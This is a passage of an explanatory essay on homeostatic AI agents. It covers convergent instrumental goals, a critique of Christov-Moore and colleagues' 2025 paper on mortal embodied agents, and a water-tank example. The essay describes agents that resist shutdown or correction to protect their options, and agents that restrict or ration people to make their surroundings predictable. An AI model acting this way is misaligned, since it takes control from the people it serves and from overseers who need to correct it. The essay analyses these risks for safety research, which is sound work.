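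Critics and defenders also disagree about whether competition would favour homeostatic agents. Critics expect training and selection to favour agents that care about the distant future, because those agents will get more done. Defenders point out that others can predict when a homeostatic agent might turn on them, for instance if they stand between it and water when it is thirsty, which should make it a better partner. Human behaviour doesn't clearly support either side. We drink until we aren't thirsty and then do something else, but some of us keep accumulating money long after we have enough for any need we are likely to have.

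### Reserves and simpler surroundings

Researchers call goals such as staying in existence or acquiring resources *convergent* and *instrumental* because they are useful for achieving almost any other goal. The Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog* describes a paper in which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled an agent whose actions use up resources and may produce new ones. They argued that, under very general assumptions, intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources.

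A homeostatic agent has a weaker motive to acquire resources than a paperclip maximiser. A second water tank helps it only by making it less likely to run dry, and a tenth tank will usually add much less safety than the second. How soon it stops adding tanks depends on how far ahead it looks and how much risk it tolerates.

Reserves help an agent to withstand disturbances, but the agent could also remove the disturbances. Sotala (2016), in *Simplifying the environment*, proposed this as a further convergent instrumental goal, in which an agent may simplify its surroundings to make them more predictable in a way that suits its goals. A farmer does something similar by draining a marsh and planting wheat in straight rows, as does a company that keeps people out of the part of a warehouse where its robots work.

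The argument applies to many kinds of agent, because a plan is more likely to succeed when fewer things can interfere with it. It's especially relevant to an agent that wants to keep certain variables steady, since almost every surprise that affects them is unwelcome. People are among the least predictable things in most environments, so an agent might want to restrict what they do even if it bears them no ill will.

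Berseth and colleagues trained game-playing agents to avoid surprise as a goal in itself, whereas Sotala's agent seeks predictability as a means to another goal. An agent that keeps a greenhouse at 20 °C may have a reason to lock the door, since opening it could change the temperature, but it has no reason to silence the birds outside, however irregular their singing, because that doesn't affect it.

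Simplifying the environment isn't always worthwhile, though. It takes effort, and an agent that can easily forecast a disturbance may not need to remove it. A greenhouse controller that can predict sunrise, for example, can turn the heating down beforehand. An agent may also benefit from variety. A farm with only one crop is easy to manage but can lose everything to a single disease. It is plausible, then, that agents tend to simplify their environments, but how strongly they do so will depend on their alternatives.

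### Mortality and care for others

Some researchers accept that a far-sighted homeostatic agent would seek control, and think this could turn out well for others. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose building agents that can suffer damage and die. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The agent is part of the world, so events can damage its sensors, its motors or the rules by which it acts.
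2. Without effort it drifts towards terminal states, from which it can't recover.
3. To avoid them for a long time, it needs to keep many options open. It therefore seeks empowerment, which measures how much its actions influence what happens next.
4. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, and cooperation often makes more possible for everyone than conflict does.
5. The agent therefore has a reason to protect others' ability to act. It may also come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, because the line between self and surroundings depends on what it can predict and coordinate with.

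When outcomes are certain, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states it can reach. If it can choose between four actions that lead to four different states, its empowerment over the next step is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a terminal state such as death, every action leads to the same state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. An agent that seeks high empowerment will therefore avoid death without a separate instruction to do so.

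The step from cooperation to care is the weakest. If an agent helps a partner because the partner keeps the agent's options open, it has no reason to go on helping once the partner is sick or replaceable. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may restrict others for short-term gain, but argue that this often backfires in an open-ended world where mistakes can be permanent. That may be true among agents that depend on each other, but it's much less clear for a powerful agent dealing with people it doesn't need, which is the case that worries AI safety researchers most.

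Treating a partner as part of oneself could partly fill this gap, because the agent would then help the partner for the partner's own sake. But it doesn't fully explain why an agent would treat its partner as a friend rather than a tool. People also rely on tools, which are predictable and well coordinated with their movements, and they throw them away when they break.

The paper contains no experiments of its own and takes its evidence from other groups' simulations. Some of these support the claims about survival. In one line of work, agents try to maximise the variety of their future actions and states. They go straight to food when their energy is low and behave more variably when it isn't. Death would end all variety, so they avoid it even though they get no reward for surviving.

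The evidence about care is weaker. In one simulation, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let a pet move around more, but only after the researchers had included the pet's states among those whose variety counted toward the agent's goal. In another, two agents both had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Being able to observe its partner's condition didn't lead an agent to help, but it did help when the researchers made the partner's deviation from its set points part of the agent's own drive.

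The second result shows that an agent will look after another if the other's needs count among its own, which is useful to know when designing a care robot. Christov-Moore and colleagues take it as support for extending the boundaries of the self to include others, but the researchers built that extension into the agent. The experiment doesn't show that vulnerable agents would come to count another's needs on their own, and the agent that only observed its partner is some evidence against that. A better test would leave the partner out of the agent's drive, let the two depend on each other for a long time, and then make the partner useless to the agent. If the agent kept helping, its behaviour would be hard to explain as self-interest.

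Christov-Moore and colleagues also argue that mortal agents would be cautious, because an agent that has learned how final some mistakes are will avoid drastic actions. But this caution protects the agent's own options, and few things are more final for it than being switched off. They admit that such an agent might resist shutdown or correction, but answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous. This is possible, but they offer no evidence for it.

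### One tank in a drought

How much a homeostatic agent tries to control its environment depends less on its set point than on how far ahead it looks, what disturbs it and what it can do. For example, an agent might have to keep a village's water tank between 20 and 100 units. The villagers use 10 units a day, and the agent can pump water from a river.

If nobody used any water and none leaked or evaporated, the agent would do nothing, however intelligent or far-sighted it was, though it might still act if it thought this could change. With ordinary use and a reliable river, an agent that looks one day ahead lets the level fall to, say, 25 and then pumps, so it acts regularly but doesn't seek wider control.

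Now suppose the river sometimes dries up for 12 days. The agent that looks one day ahead may enter the drought with the tank at 35, and the level then falls below 20 on the second day. An agent that looks a month ahead keeps the tank full whenever it can, so it has 80 units to spare and lasts eight days. An agent that can only run the pump can't last longer than that.

If it can also order building work, it will order a second tank. If it controls the taps, it can take the easier option of cutting the villagers' use by a third, to about 6.7 units a day, so that 80 units last 12 days. It might start rationing well before the drought if it expects the villagers to object. Its goal is still to keep the tank between 20 and 100 units, and controlling people is only a means to that.

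A designer could prevent this by taking away the agent's control of the taps, making it look only a day ahead, or adding a set point for how much water each household gets. Without that control, and with only one tank, the agent can't keep the level above 20 for more than eight days of drought. An agent that looks only a day ahead may not manage even two days. With a set point for the households, the agent has to weigh their needs against the level in the tank, and someone has to decide how much weight each goal gets.
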